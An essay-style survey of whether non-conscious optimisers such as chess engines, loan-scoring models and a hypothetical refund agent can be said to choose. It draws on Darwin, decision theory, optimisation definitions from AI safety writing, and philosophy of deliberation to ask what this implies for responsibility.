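# Whether non-conscious optimisers can be said to choose, and what follows for responsibility

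## What the question asks

An optimiser is a process or system whose results score high on some measure because it searches, steers or filters towards them. A chess engine searches for moves that score well. A thermostat is an optimiser in a looser sense, since it steers a room towards a set temperature. People describe such systems with verbs they learned to use for one another, saying that the engine *chose* to give up its queen or that the bank's software *decided* against the loan. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system without conscious experience can do what those verbs describe. The answer bears on who is responsible when the system's output harms someone.

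Charles Darwin had to deal with a version of this problem in 1861. Readers had objected that his term "natural selection" implies somebody selecting. He had chosen it by analogy with animal breeders, who pick out individuals with a trait they want and breed from them. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, a history of the term, the botanist Asa Gray raised the point privately in 1857, before *On the Origin of Species* was published. Henry Holland later complained that the phrase could mean a necessity, an accident, an instinct or an act of will. The zoologist John Edward Gray thought it could not apply to plants, since they have no volition.

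Darwin replied in the third edition of the *Origin*, published in April 1861 (Chancellor, *Darwin's Origin of species, third edition (1861)*). Darwin Online has the full text of the paragraph he added. He granted that "natural selection" is, taken literally, a "misnomer", which he strengthened to "false term" in 1869. But he argued that nobody objects when chemists speak of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although an acid does not elect the base it combines with, or when an author writes that gravity rules the planets. Everyone knows what such metaphors mean, he wrote, and they are "almost necessary for brevity". By "Nature" he meant only the combined action of many natural laws.

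"Selection" was an honest shorthand because Darwin could state the same facts without the word. He had done so for Gray in 1857, writing that any slight variation useful to a living thing tends to persist, because of the struggle for life, and tends to pass to its offspring.

Darwin expected the objection to his shorthand to fade with familiarity, but five years later it had not. Wallace told him, in the letter *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, that intelligent readers still supposed the process to need an intelligent "chooser", and urged him to adopt Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest". In his answer, *To A. R. Wallace 5 July 1866*, Darwin liked the phrase but pointed out that it cannot serve as a noun governing a verb. The same need for a subject and a verb accounts for a good deal of present-day talk about AI. People say "The model chose the cheaper supplier" because describing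 the arithmetic would take a paragraph.

The question is whether "the model chose" is shorthand like Darwin's or sometimes literally true. Being able to describe the same events without the word "choose" does not settle this. An engineer could in principle describe everything a program does that way, but a physiologist could in principle do the same for a person ordering lunch, and few would conclude that the person did not choose. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), distinguishes two standards. Ascribing a belief or an intention to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Darwin defended his term as useful and gave up any claim that it was literally correct. The open question for AI systems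 is whether "chose" is ever legitimate as well as useful.

### Optimisers and learned models

The word "optimiser" has a narrow use and a wide one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the narrow one, in which an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Producing good results does not make something an optimiser in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in, but the person who designed it did the searching.

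Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* that this narrow use leaves out systems that steer without searching. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight, so it cannot try a thousand and keep the best, and it uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies. Demski would count both kinds of system as optimisation but study them separately. The wide use suits an inquiry into choice better, because the narrow one would rule out a thermostat before anyone had asked whether it chooses.

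A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by hand. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act covers their software, use the example of a spam filter. People label a large set of emails as spam or not spam, and the system learns patterns from these and then sorts unlabelled emails.

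Two quite different things happen in that example. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, a learning algorithm runs the formula on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. It repeats this a great many times. If θ stands for the parameters and *L*(θ) for the average error on the training examples, training is a search for a θ that makes *L*(θ) small. Then training stops, and normally θ stops changing. Running the model means computing *f*(*x*, θ) for a new email *x*: the email goes in, the arithmetic runs, a label comes out. There is no correct answer to compare the label with, and nothing adjusts. (Some systems do go on learning in use. The Commission treats this as an optional feature.)

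So "the model chose" can refer to two different events. During training, the learning algorithm selects one set of parameters from an enormous number of possible sets, and it counts as an optimiser even on the narrow definition. The trained model selects an output each time it runs, and whether it is an optimiser in that narrow sense depends on what sort of program training produced. The goal of the training also does not determine what the finished program steers towards. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where all the doors are red, with a reward for reaching a door. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects, since either behaviour would have earned the full reward in training.

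### Two senses of "conscious"

"Conscious" is as ambiguous as "chose". The standard distinction, from the philosopher Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), is between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste salt or have a headache. Block admits that no non-circular definition is available and that one can only point to examples.

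Access consciousness does have a definition. A state is access-conscious if its content is "poised", in Block's word, for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes "poised" to describe a disposition, so someone's knowledge of where they parked can be access-conscious even while they aren't using it.

Block's main example is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess well when an experimenter makes them say whether a line there was vertical or horizontal. They do not use the information unprompted. Block argued that this does not show that experience is what lets information guide reasoning and action, because the patients lack both experience and access for the things they cannot see, and the lack of access may explain the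 deficit. It is easy to make the same mistake about choosing. Choosing plausibly requires that information about the options be available to control action, but a further argument is needed to show that it requires experience.

In the question of whether non-conscious optimisers can choose, "non-conscious" means lacking phenomenal consciousness. A system that is non-conscious in this sense could still use information in its reasoning, its actions and what it says.

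### Six cases

Arguments about choice tend to go wrong when each side has a different machine in mind. These six cases differ enough to test a definition.

- Natural selection. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit what made the difference. Over many generations the population comes to fit its surroundings, though nobody has compared the variants.
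- A thermostat. It measures the temperature of a room and compares the reading with a set value. If the room is too cold it turns the heating on, and once the room is warm enough it turns the heating off.
- A chess engine. It works through sequences of legal moves, gives the positions at the end of them a numerical score, and assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the engine. It then plays the move with the best score on that assumption.
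- A loan-scoring model. A learning algorithm has used the records of past borrowers to fit a formula that turns an applicant's details into an estimated chance of default. The bank lends to applicants whose estimate falls below a cut-off and turns down the others.
- A refund agent. A shop connects a language model, which is a learned model that produces text, to its order records and its payment system, and instructs it to rule on refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, writes out some reasoning, and then pays or refuses and gives its grounds.
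- A sleepwalker. Someone gets out of bed while still partly asleep, goes to the kitchen and takes things out of the cupboards. They respond to the objects around them well enough to avoid the table, but the working assumption is that they experience none of it.

The thermostat is included because it is so simple. McCarthy was willing to say that even a thermostat has beliefs, so it is a good test of how far mental vocabulary can be extended before it becomes uninformative.

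The European Commission's non-binding guidelines use the language of choice without implying that a system has a mind. They explain "decisions" as "conclusions or choices made by a system", and add that a recommendation becomes a decision when it takes effect automatically. Suppose one bank passes the loan-scoring model's score to a loan officer, who makes up their own mind, while another bank's software acts on the same score directly. In the Commission's terms, the model recommends at the first bank and decides at the second, though its formula and parameters are the same at both. Regulators have good reason to care about that difference, but it is a difference in the banks' procedures, and whether the model chooses as the loan officer does is a separate question. The Commission's definition of an AI system does not answer that question either. The guidelines give a chess program that uses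 this kind of look-ahead, with a hand-written scoring rule, as an example of software outside the definition, while the spam filter falls inside it.

The refund agent is hypothetical, but close to what Visa has planned. Maruccia (2026), in *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year, now wants AI to take over*, describes six AI tools for handling contested payments, most of which the company planned to roll out during 2026. They draft replies to customers, summarise merchants' documents and give staff predictions to work from. The refund agent goes further by deciding claims on its own.

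The sleepwalker is the only one of the six who is a person. The same person awake is a clear example of a chooser, so comparing the two states should isolate what consciousness contributes. It does so only roughly, because much besides experience may change during sleepwalking. *Awake or Sleeping?*, a review of such states, describes sleepwalking as arising in non-REM sleep and blurring the usual boundary between sleeping and waking. The behaviour can also be complex. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* lists sustained conversation and the handling of objects, and in extreme cases driving and homicide.

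### Three questions that run together

Whether a system chooses, whether it is conscious and whether it is responsible for what it does are different questions. Darwin's critics confused the first two when they inferred from the word "selection" that he must be crediting plants with a will. Discussions of AI often confuse all three. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, notes that public and sometimes scientific discussion readily moves between technical and philosophical senses of "agent" and ends up attributing "decisions" and "choices" to AI systems. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, one of the symposium's speakers, warned that calling the systems agents may confuse people about responsibility and trust.

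Even in ordinary cases, the questions of whether someone is conscious, chooses and is responsible can have different answers. A toddler who reaches for the red cup and pushes away the blue one is conscious and, on most accounts, choosing, but nobody holds the toddler responsible as they would an adult. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect that no one in the company chose.

One common line of thought would connect all three questions. Choosing requires experience, and this system has none, so it does not choose. One is responsible only for what one chooses, or for what follows from it, so the system is not responsible for anything. Both inferences are valid, so the argument rests on its two general premises, that choosing requires experience and that responsibility requires choice. Someone could accept either premise and reject the other. "Responsible" also covers several things,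 from being the source of an act to being a fair target for blame, and the second premise may hold for only some of them. Even if the whole argument succeeds, nothing follows about whether the bank or the shop is responsible.

The question's remaining assumption is that the system has no experience. Nobody disputes this for natural selection, and hardly anyone does for a thermostat, but it is much less secure for the sleepwalker. *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes* describes 79 episodes in 20 patients. Of these, 28 were sleep-talking episodes, and after 56% of those the patients reported having experienced something. The reports were made after the event by people who had only just woken, but they are enough to make "the sleepwalker feels nothing" a stipulation about an imagined case.

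This assumption is hard to test for AI systems. Tegan Maharaj, another speaker at the symposium, pointed out that researchers can tie agency to observable features such as long-term planning, whereas consciousness has no widely accepted computational equivalent. The limited evidence about current systems comes from studying them, not from defining "optimiser". Someone who suspects that the refund agent has experiences can still ask whether a system without them could choose, but if the suspicion is right, the answer won't apply to that agent.

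## What an optimiser does when it selects

Economists use "choose" in a sense that doesn't refer to minds. If *X* is the set of all options that might ever be on offer, a menu is any non-empty part of *X*, and a choice function *c* assigns to each menu *A* one member of that menu, *c*(*A*). (Other versions let the function return several options, to allow for ties.) For someone looking for work, the function lists the job they would take from every possible combination of offers, including combinations they will never receive. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) presents the choice function as a description of behaviour, separate from preferences, which it treats as a person's mental attitude to the options. The pairing of menus with options could come from a person, a committee, a formula or a list drawn up at random, and it would still be a choice function.

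### When choices amount to maximising

Osborne and Rubinstein call a choice function *rationalizable* if its choices fit some ranking of the options in *X*, so that *c*(*A*) is always the highest-ranked member of *A*. The test for this, known as property α, is that removing unchosen options from a menu never changes the choice.

When *X* is finite, a choice function is rationalizable exactly when it has property α. A rationalizable function has α because the best member of a menu is still the best after other members are removed. Conversely, if a function has α, we can build a ranking that rationalizes it. We rank *c*(*X*) first, the function's choice from the remaining options second, and so on until none are left. Let *m* be the highest-ranked member of any menu *A*. When *m* was ranked, the function chose it from a set that included all of *A*, so by α it also chooses *m* from *A*. With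 three options there are 24 possible choice functions (three possible picks from the full menu, and two from each of the three pairs). Only six are rationalizable, one for each way of ordering the three options.

The standard violation is to choose *a* from {*a*, *b*} but *b* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The first choice implies that *a* ranks above *b*, and the second implies the opposite. People do this quite often. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 people to choose between camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, with 8.3 and 9 megapixels. B got 52%. When they added camera C, which is worse than B on both counts, hardly anyone chose it, but B's share rose to 68%.

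Some violations of consistency are sensible. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story of Luce and Raiffa's about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon when the alternative is steak. When he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, which he detests, he switches to steak, because a kitchen that cooks them can probably cook a good steak. Amartya Sen gives the example of a guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would take one if there were two. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

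The refund agent could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose the shop has instructed it to pay cash only if a replacement is also available. When the menu is store credit and cash, it gives store credit. When the menu also includes a replacement, it pays cash. No ranking of the three remedies produces both results. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) handle cases like this by listing the combinations of menu and option that a norm forbids, and requiring only that the chosen option be the best of those permitted. If the norm forbids cash on the two-item menu, the agent's behaviour fits a ranking of cash, then store credit, then replacement.

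This repair works for any choice function, though. Bossert and Suzumura place no restriction on where the norms come from, so someone could posit a norm that forbids, on every menu, everything except what the system took. Redescribing the options can have a similar effect. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a voter who always takes the median candidate, which violates α if the options are candidates. If the options are positions such as "median" and "one left of the median", the voter's choices fit a ranking.

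So property α is a poor test of whether a system chooses. The camera buyers failed it although they were plainly choosing, and a list drawn up at random could pass it by luck. Passing it also reveals little about a mind. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, consider treating a person as a robot that receives a menu and returns an option. Rationalizability then means only that how the options are offered makes no difference, so offering *c* first, and *a* or *b* if the robot turns *c* down, gives the same result as offering all three together. They also imagine someone whose behaviour consistently minimises their own happiness. A ranking can represent that behaviour, but it is the reverse of what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences reports a similar view, that machines, plants and institutions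 have no preferences as states of mind but may still behave in ways that a ranking describes.

### What sampling adds

Choice functions leave out chance, which matters for the refund agent. Suppose that for one claim the model gives a refund a score of 2, store credit 1 and refusal 0. (This simplifies a good deal, since a language model scores possible next fragments of text and produces a ruling over many such steps.) A program that always took the top score would pay the refund. It would also satisfy α, provided each option's score did not depend on what else was on the menu.

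Language models usually turn the scores into probabilities and draw from them at random. The standard conversion is called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. At *T* = 1 the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.67 for the refund, 0.24 for store credit and 0.09 for refusal. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The customer's chance of a refusal falls from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 60, though the model's scores for the claim are the same. As the temperature approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1, and at very high temperatures the three probabilities are nearly equal.

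To draw, the program generates a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.67 it pays the refund, between 0.67 and 0.91 it gives store credit, and above 0.91 it refuses.

Sampling makes the agent look less consistent than its scores are. Suppose the agent rules once with all three remedies available and once with only the refund and store credit. On the shorter menu the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the odds between the two remedies are the same as before, about 2.7 to 1. But the chance that the two rulings violate α is about 0.36 (0.67 × 0.27 for a refund followed by store credit, plus 0.24 × 0.73 for the reverse), even though the scores have not changed.

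Sampling adds variety, which is useful to someone who wants several drafts of a letter, but it adds no evaluation, because the scoring is over before the draw. If two customers make identical claims and one gets a refund while the other gets a refusal, only the draw explains the difference. This may look like a kind of freedom, since the agent really could have ruled differently on the same claim. But if choosing means settling on an option because of how one evaluates it against the alternatives, the refusal is a worse example of choosing than the refund.

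### Searching, steering and proposing

A choice function records results and leaves out how the system reached them. AI safety researchers have tried to define the mechanisms.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation by whether the system can try its options. In selection, a process produces a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and produces another. Looking at one candidate does not make the next one better or worse, and only the final output matters. In control, the system gets a single trajectory, and each step changes which steps are available later. An observer can compare the output of a selection process with a candidate drawn at random from the same pool, but a controller's alternatives are hypothetical, so the observer has to decide what would have happened otherwise. A chess engine does both. The game as a whole is control, because the engine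 cannot take back a move, but within each turn it selects among possible moves.

*The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. This definition does not require identifying a separate optimiser. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies. Billiard balls on a table do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A neural network that identifies faces in a single pass does not qualify either.

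Deliberation can also be defined algorithmically, as a process in which a system *proposes* candidates, *promotes* some over others by some criterion, and *acts* on the result. If there is only ever one candidate, the process is a reaction. The table applies all three definitions to the six cases. Demski's essay discusses natural selection, thermostats and chess programs, and the remaining entries apply the definitions to new cases.

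| Case | Selection or control | Optimising system (Flint) | Proposes, promotes and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Selection, repeated each generation | Yes, while the surroundings stay fairly stable | Yes: mutation supplies variants and some out-reproduce others |
| Thermostat | Control | Yes, together with the room, which warms up again after someone opens a window | No: one response to each reading |
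| Chess engine | Control across the game, selection within each move | Yes, together with the board and an opponent it can beat | Yes |
| Loan-scoring model | Selection at its most basic: a filter | No: one pass through a formula | Barely: one estimate and one cut-off |
| Refund agent | Control across the claim, selection among outputs | Partly: it moves towards a closed claim if it retries steps that fail | Yes, if it compares possible rulings; otherwise only among fragments of text |
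| Sleepwalker | Control | Yes, in getting to the kitchen and round the table | Unclear |

A refund agent that looks an order up again after a failed search, and asks the customer for a missing receipt, moves robustly towards closing the claim, but this is no evidence that it steers towards any particular ruling. Natural selection meets the definition of deliberation more clearly than the sleepwalker does, even though nobody compares the variants. This suggests that the definition is broader than the everyday meaning of the word.

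### Which optimiser would be the chooser

With a learned model, the chooser could be either the training process or the trained model itself. When a model that handles refunds rejects a claim, one might say that training made the choice and the model carried it out.

It is disputable whether training selects in the way that natural selection does. *Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between processes guided by prediction and processes shaped by selection, classes gradient descent (training by small changes to the parameters) as selection. A commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates and no culling. Another replied that each update can be seen as the winner among all the small steps the algorithm might have taken. But even if training does select, it selects parameters, and this customer's claim was not part of that process.

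Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the *base optimiser*. If the model it produces runs a search of its own, they call that model a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below". The learning algorithm evaluates models by the base objective, and the mesa-optimiser evaluates its possible outputs by the mesa-objective. No programmer writes down the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training. Once training has finished, the model's output depends on the mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective.

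They illustrate this with evolution, while warning that the analogy is loose. To a first approximation, evolution favours organisms whose genes spread, and it produced human brains, which pursue goals of their own. Someone who decides not to have children does badly by that standard. Nobody would say that evolution made the decision, although it shaped the brain that did. By the same reasoning, if the refund agent compares possible rulings by an internal criterion, then the agent is the candidate for having made the choice, and training is part of how it came to have that criterion.

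The loan-scoring model, by contrast, does not search, so it is not a mesa-optimiser. The learning algorithm produced a formula, the bank's staff set a cut-off, and the formula gave this applicant a score. Nothing weighed lending to her against refusing her, unless comparing her score with the cut-off counts as weighing. It seems wrong to say that the model, or its training, chose to refuse her. The bank adopted a policy, and her application did not meet it.

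An observer cannot always tell from behaviour whether a model is searching, because one that had absorbed many good responses might do as well in familiar situations. The two should differ in unfamiliar situations, where, according to *Optimisation*, a system guided by prediction should keep achieving its goal and a system shaped only by selection should do so much less reliably. Hubinger and colleagues treat the question as one of internal structure. They cite TreeQN, a neural network designed to plan by searching through an internal model of what might happen next, and argue that training could in principle produce something similar without anyone intending it. Filan takes a similar view in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and later described agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". Demski is less sure that search marks the boundary, and suspects that systems become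 "agent-like" before they reach it.

### Water running downhill

Suppose a stream always runs down the steepest channel open to it. If someone dams a channel it wasn't using, its course does not change, so it satisfies α, and a ranking of channels by steepness represents its behaviour. It also minimises something, since water loses potential energy as it runs downhill. Flint's definition covers the ball in the valley, and seems to cover the stream for the same reason. So either the stream chooses, or choosing requires more than meeting these definitions.

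One reply is that anything can be made to look like an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a brick arguably has a "behavioural objective", meaning a goal one could infer from what it does. The goal might score 1 if the brick does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. *Defining optimization*, a page on the search for a formal definition of optimising systems, similarly notes that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. The page does not treat this as a serious problem, and it is right, because a goal written down after the fact cannot be used to predict anything.

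But the stream is a harder case than the brick, because ranking channels by steepness predicts which way the water will go at a fork that nobody has seen yet. If the only extra requirement is that the ranking make real predictions, the stream meets it, unlike the brick.

*Defining optimization* accepts that simple systems that settle into a fixed state are optimisers, though boring ones. Someone could likewise say that streams choose. This is coherent, but it leaves the word with little meaning. If a customer were told that the agent chose to refuse her claim, "chose" would mean no more than it does in "the water chose the eastern channel".

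The alternative is to look for what the stream lacks, and two of Flint's measures help. One is *retargetability*, or how small a change would give the system a different target. Turning a dial is enough for the thermostat, and reversing the sign of the score would make a chess engine play to lose, but sending the ball somewhere else means reshaping the valley. The other is *duality*, the extent to which one part of the system optimises another. A thermostat is distinct from the room it heats. In a growing tree, Flint argues, no part does the optimising, and the same seems true of the ball in the valley. Without such a part, it is hard to say what the chooser would be.

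Unlike a thermostat or a chess engine, the stream also cannot make a mistake. A candle held under a thermostat's sensor will turn off the heating in a freezing room. A chess engine will play a losing move if its scoring rule rates the resulting position too highly. If an engineer changed the score of a move the engine was about to reject, the engine might play it even though the board was the same. These devices have an internal state that stands in for how things are or how good an option is, and that state can be wrong. The stream has no such state, and the slope acts on it directly. A system can settle on an option *because of how it evaluates that option* only if the evaluation is distinct from the option itself.

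Natural selection, like the stream, does not meet this requirement. It involves only an organism's survival and reproduction, with no estimate of fitness that could be mistaken, whereas a breeder can misjudge a pigeon. Darwin's concession that his term was literally a misnomer therefore holds up, for a more specific reason than the absence of a will.

The thermostat is mistaken only by the standards of the people who installed it, since the sensor measured its own temperature correctly. Even so, it differs from the stream, which has no sensor to give a misleading reading. The thermostat is still a marginal case, because it has a reading and a set value but nothing that represents what would happen if the heating stayed off. The chess engine scores the moves it rejects as well as the one it plays, and the rejected moves' scores help to determine which move it plays.

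## Picking, choosing and deliberating

A chess engine compares moves before it plays one, but Aristotle thought choosing required more than comparing. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he held that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. Neither does an adult who acts on the spur of the moment, because choice has to come out of deliberation. Aristotle described deliberation as working backwards from a goal. A doctor takes the goal of healing a patient as given and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, and so on until reaching something the doctor can do now. For Aristotle, to choose is to desire that step because of the reasoning that led to it.

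Thomas Hobbes gave an undemanding account of deliberation in chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651). He described it as a succession of appetites and aversions, hopes and fears, about an action, which goes on until the person acts or gives up the idea. On this account, the will is the last appetite before the act. Hobbes saw the same alternation in animals and concluded that they deliberate too.

A chess engine fits both Hobbes's and Aristotle's accounts of deliberation fairly well. If it searches deeper as time passes, it may rate a knight move best after one second and a rook move best after five, and it plays the move it rates best when its time runs out. This resembles Hobbes's succession of appetites, with the final top-rated move as the will. The engine also searches for the means to a fixed end, winning, as Aristotle's doctor does with healing. But both accounts assume a creature that wants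 something, and it is unclear whether having a score that steers its play means the engine wants anything.

### A balance with equal weights

If people always do what their strongest motive favours, someone with two equally strong, conflicting motives should be unable to act. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and the English theologian Samuel Clarke argued about this in 1715 and 1716. Clarke was standing in for Isaac Newton, according to Roger Ariew's introduction to the *Correspondence* (2000).

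Leibniz compared motives to weights in a balance. Clarke objected, in a letter he published in *A Collection of Papers* (1717), that a balance is passive, so nothing moves it when the weights are equal. An agent, he argued, can move itself, and may have a very good reason to act even when two ways of acting are indifferent. A hungry person in front of two identical dates, for example, has a good reason to eat one of them.

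Leibniz's answer appears in Jonathan Bennett's modernised edition of the *Exchange of papers between Leibniz and Clarke* (2007). He conceded that motives are the mind's own dispositions to act and don't push on it from outside, so he thought a mind that preferred the weaker motive would be acting against itself. He also argued that nobody has a sufficient reason to act without a sufficient reason to act in one particular way, because every act is a particular event. And he denied that nature contains two things exactly alike, even two leaves or two drops of water.

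The denial doesn't help him much, because two dates can differ in ways that the hungry person hasn't noticed or doesn't care about, and then the reasons for taking each are equal. His demand for a reason to act in one particular way is more serious, but he confuses reasons with causes. Something must explain why the hand went to the left-hand date, but it could be something the eater never took into account, such as that date being nearer the hand.

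The hymn-writer Isaac Watts took Clarke's side, arguing that scales need an outside cause to move them, whereas a spirit can move itself. He added that the will can make an option good by choosing it, as someone who settles on unoccupied land makes it their own. The American theologian Jonathan Edwards replied in *Concerning the Will determining in things which are perfectly indifferent*, a section of his *Freedom of the Will* (1754). Edwards argued that to choose one thing over another is already to prefer it, so a preference that comes from the choice comes from itself, and a mind that chooses while wholly indifferent "chooses without choosing".

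Edwards also explained how people get out of such situations. Suppose a friend asks him to touch any one of the 64 squares on a chessboard. He first decides to touch one because his friend asked. He then decides to leave the matter to accident, say by touching whichever square most catches his eye, because that is convenient. Finally, he touches that square because doing so carries out his plan. He is not indifferent about *what to do* at any step, though he never prefers one square to another. Edwards compares leaving the matter to accident with being guided by the fall of a die, which has causes like anything else.

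This answers Watts, but it also shows that a person can take an object without preferring it to the alternatives, and a word for that would be useful.

### Picking

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). On their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when "differences in one's preferences" determine which alternative they take, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of seemingly identical ones, and would rather take one than none. It adds that picking need not be trivial, since important reasons can be evenly balanced just as unimportant ones can.

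People often settle on a method of picking. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup from a row of identical ones. The shopper adopted this habit because they had no preference among the cans, though an observer might infer that they prefer left-hand ones.

Suppose a chess engine has 30 legal moves, gives two of them the same top score, and draws a random number to decide between them. It discarded the other 28 because of their scores. If choosing is settling on something because of a comparative evaluation, the engine chose to play one of the two and then picked between them at random. An engine that always keeps the first top-scoring move it finds is also picking, and its consistency is no more evidence of a preference than the shopper's.

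The engine's random tie-breaking counts as picking, not as a lottery. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking, in which the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, from using a formal lottery such as a coin toss. The engine's random-number routine is part of the process by which it settles on a move, so it is more like the movement of the shopper's hand than like a coin that the shopper decides to toss. The real difference from the shopper is that a programmer adopted the tie-breaking method. The engine still picks, as does a shopper who learned the left-hand habit from a parent, but only the programmer had a reason for using that method.

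There can be substantial reasons for breaking ties in a particular way. Pettigrew's example is the presumption of innocence, by which a court acquits when the evidence is evenly balanced, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A shop could likewise instruct its refund agent to favour the customer whenever a claim is evenly balanced, and the shop would then have supplied the reason for the tie-break.

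Random sampling, described in the previous section, can produce mere selection. If the refund agent scores a refund highest but the draw produces a refusal, the refusal isn't a pick, because there was no tie, and it isn't a choice, because the evaluation favoured the refund. In Edwards's terms, whoever set the agent's temperature chose to be guided by a die. A program that draws an option at random without evaluating any of them doesn't pick either, because it never found the options equal.

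### Hard choices

Sometimes reasons fail to settle a choice even though the options are not equally good. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) describes someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, improving the pie with whipped cream would make the pie tastier than the sorbet. But the taster may still find neither tastier, so the original two were not equally tasty. The taster doesn't lack information, since nobody is better placed to judge what tastes good to them.

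Chang concludes that options can be *on a par*, which is a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equal. Choices between careers are often like this. The fitting response depends on how the options compare, and a system that gives each option a single score cannot represent all the possibilities:

| How the options compare | Response, according to Chang | What a system with one score per option does |
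|---|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it | Takes the option with the higher score |
| Equally good | Pick either | Breaks the tie |
| On a par | Commit to one or drift into one | Treats one as better, or both as equal |
| Not comparable | Plump for one, without the guidance of reasons | Treats one as better, or both as equal |

*Committing* means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, such as the financial security of a legal career, and so creating a new reason. *Drifting* means taking an option without doing this, perhaps because it is the easiest. Chang regards both as rational.

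Goodman, in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's account to argue that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, also sees a difficulty but explains it more technically. If options A and B have equal scores, and an improved option A+ scores higher than A, then A+ also scores higher than B. Any improvement, however small, breaks a tie, so no pair of scored options can behave like the sorbet and the pie. Listing the options that no alternative beats on every count does not help, because the list mixes hard choices with easy ones. Nor does checking whether a system gives two options nearly equal probabilities, since these could equally reflect uncertainty or a tie.

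Wang suggests, but does not build, a system with several scoring rules that settles on an option only when all the rules agree. Suppose a replacement rates 9 for value and 5 for convenience, and store credit rates 5 and 9. A rule that weights value at 0.6 and convenience at 0.4 gives the replacement 7.4 and the credit 6.6. A rule with the weights reversed gives 6.6 and 7.4. Raising the credit's value rating to 5.5 changes its scores to 6.9 and 7.6, and the rules still disagree. The system would have identified a hard choice, and a small improvement would not have made it easy.

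Wang thinks resolving a hard choice is more difficult, because it involves changing one's own objectives through deliberation. Some systems modify their scoring rules, but only under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes. This seems to be an argument about autonomy more than about choice. Most choices are not hard in Chang's sense, and a system that cannot resolve the hard ones might still make the rest.

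Wang acknowledges that language models complicate the argument because they can generate text saying that a choice is hard. Wang thinks they do this by predicting the next piece of text, which amounts to playing the role of a decision-maker, and that it is a mistake to treat them as decision-makers outright. This is partly because it is difficult to interpret what happens inside a model as weighing anything. That difficulty is a reason to doubt that weighing occurs, but it doesn't rule it out.

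Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, treat the ability to create a reason for choosing between tied options as a mark of agency. In their example, a manager with two equally suitable job candidates decides to count one candidate's membership of a debate club as the reason to hire them. They argue that AI systems can break ties only by logic, mathematics, an arbitrary fixed rule or chance. Most of their examples of AI systems are groups of neural networks that vote on a classification, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. When the vote is tied, the system might favour the animal more common in its training data, combine the networks' confidence levels, go with the network with the lowest index number, or draw a random number.

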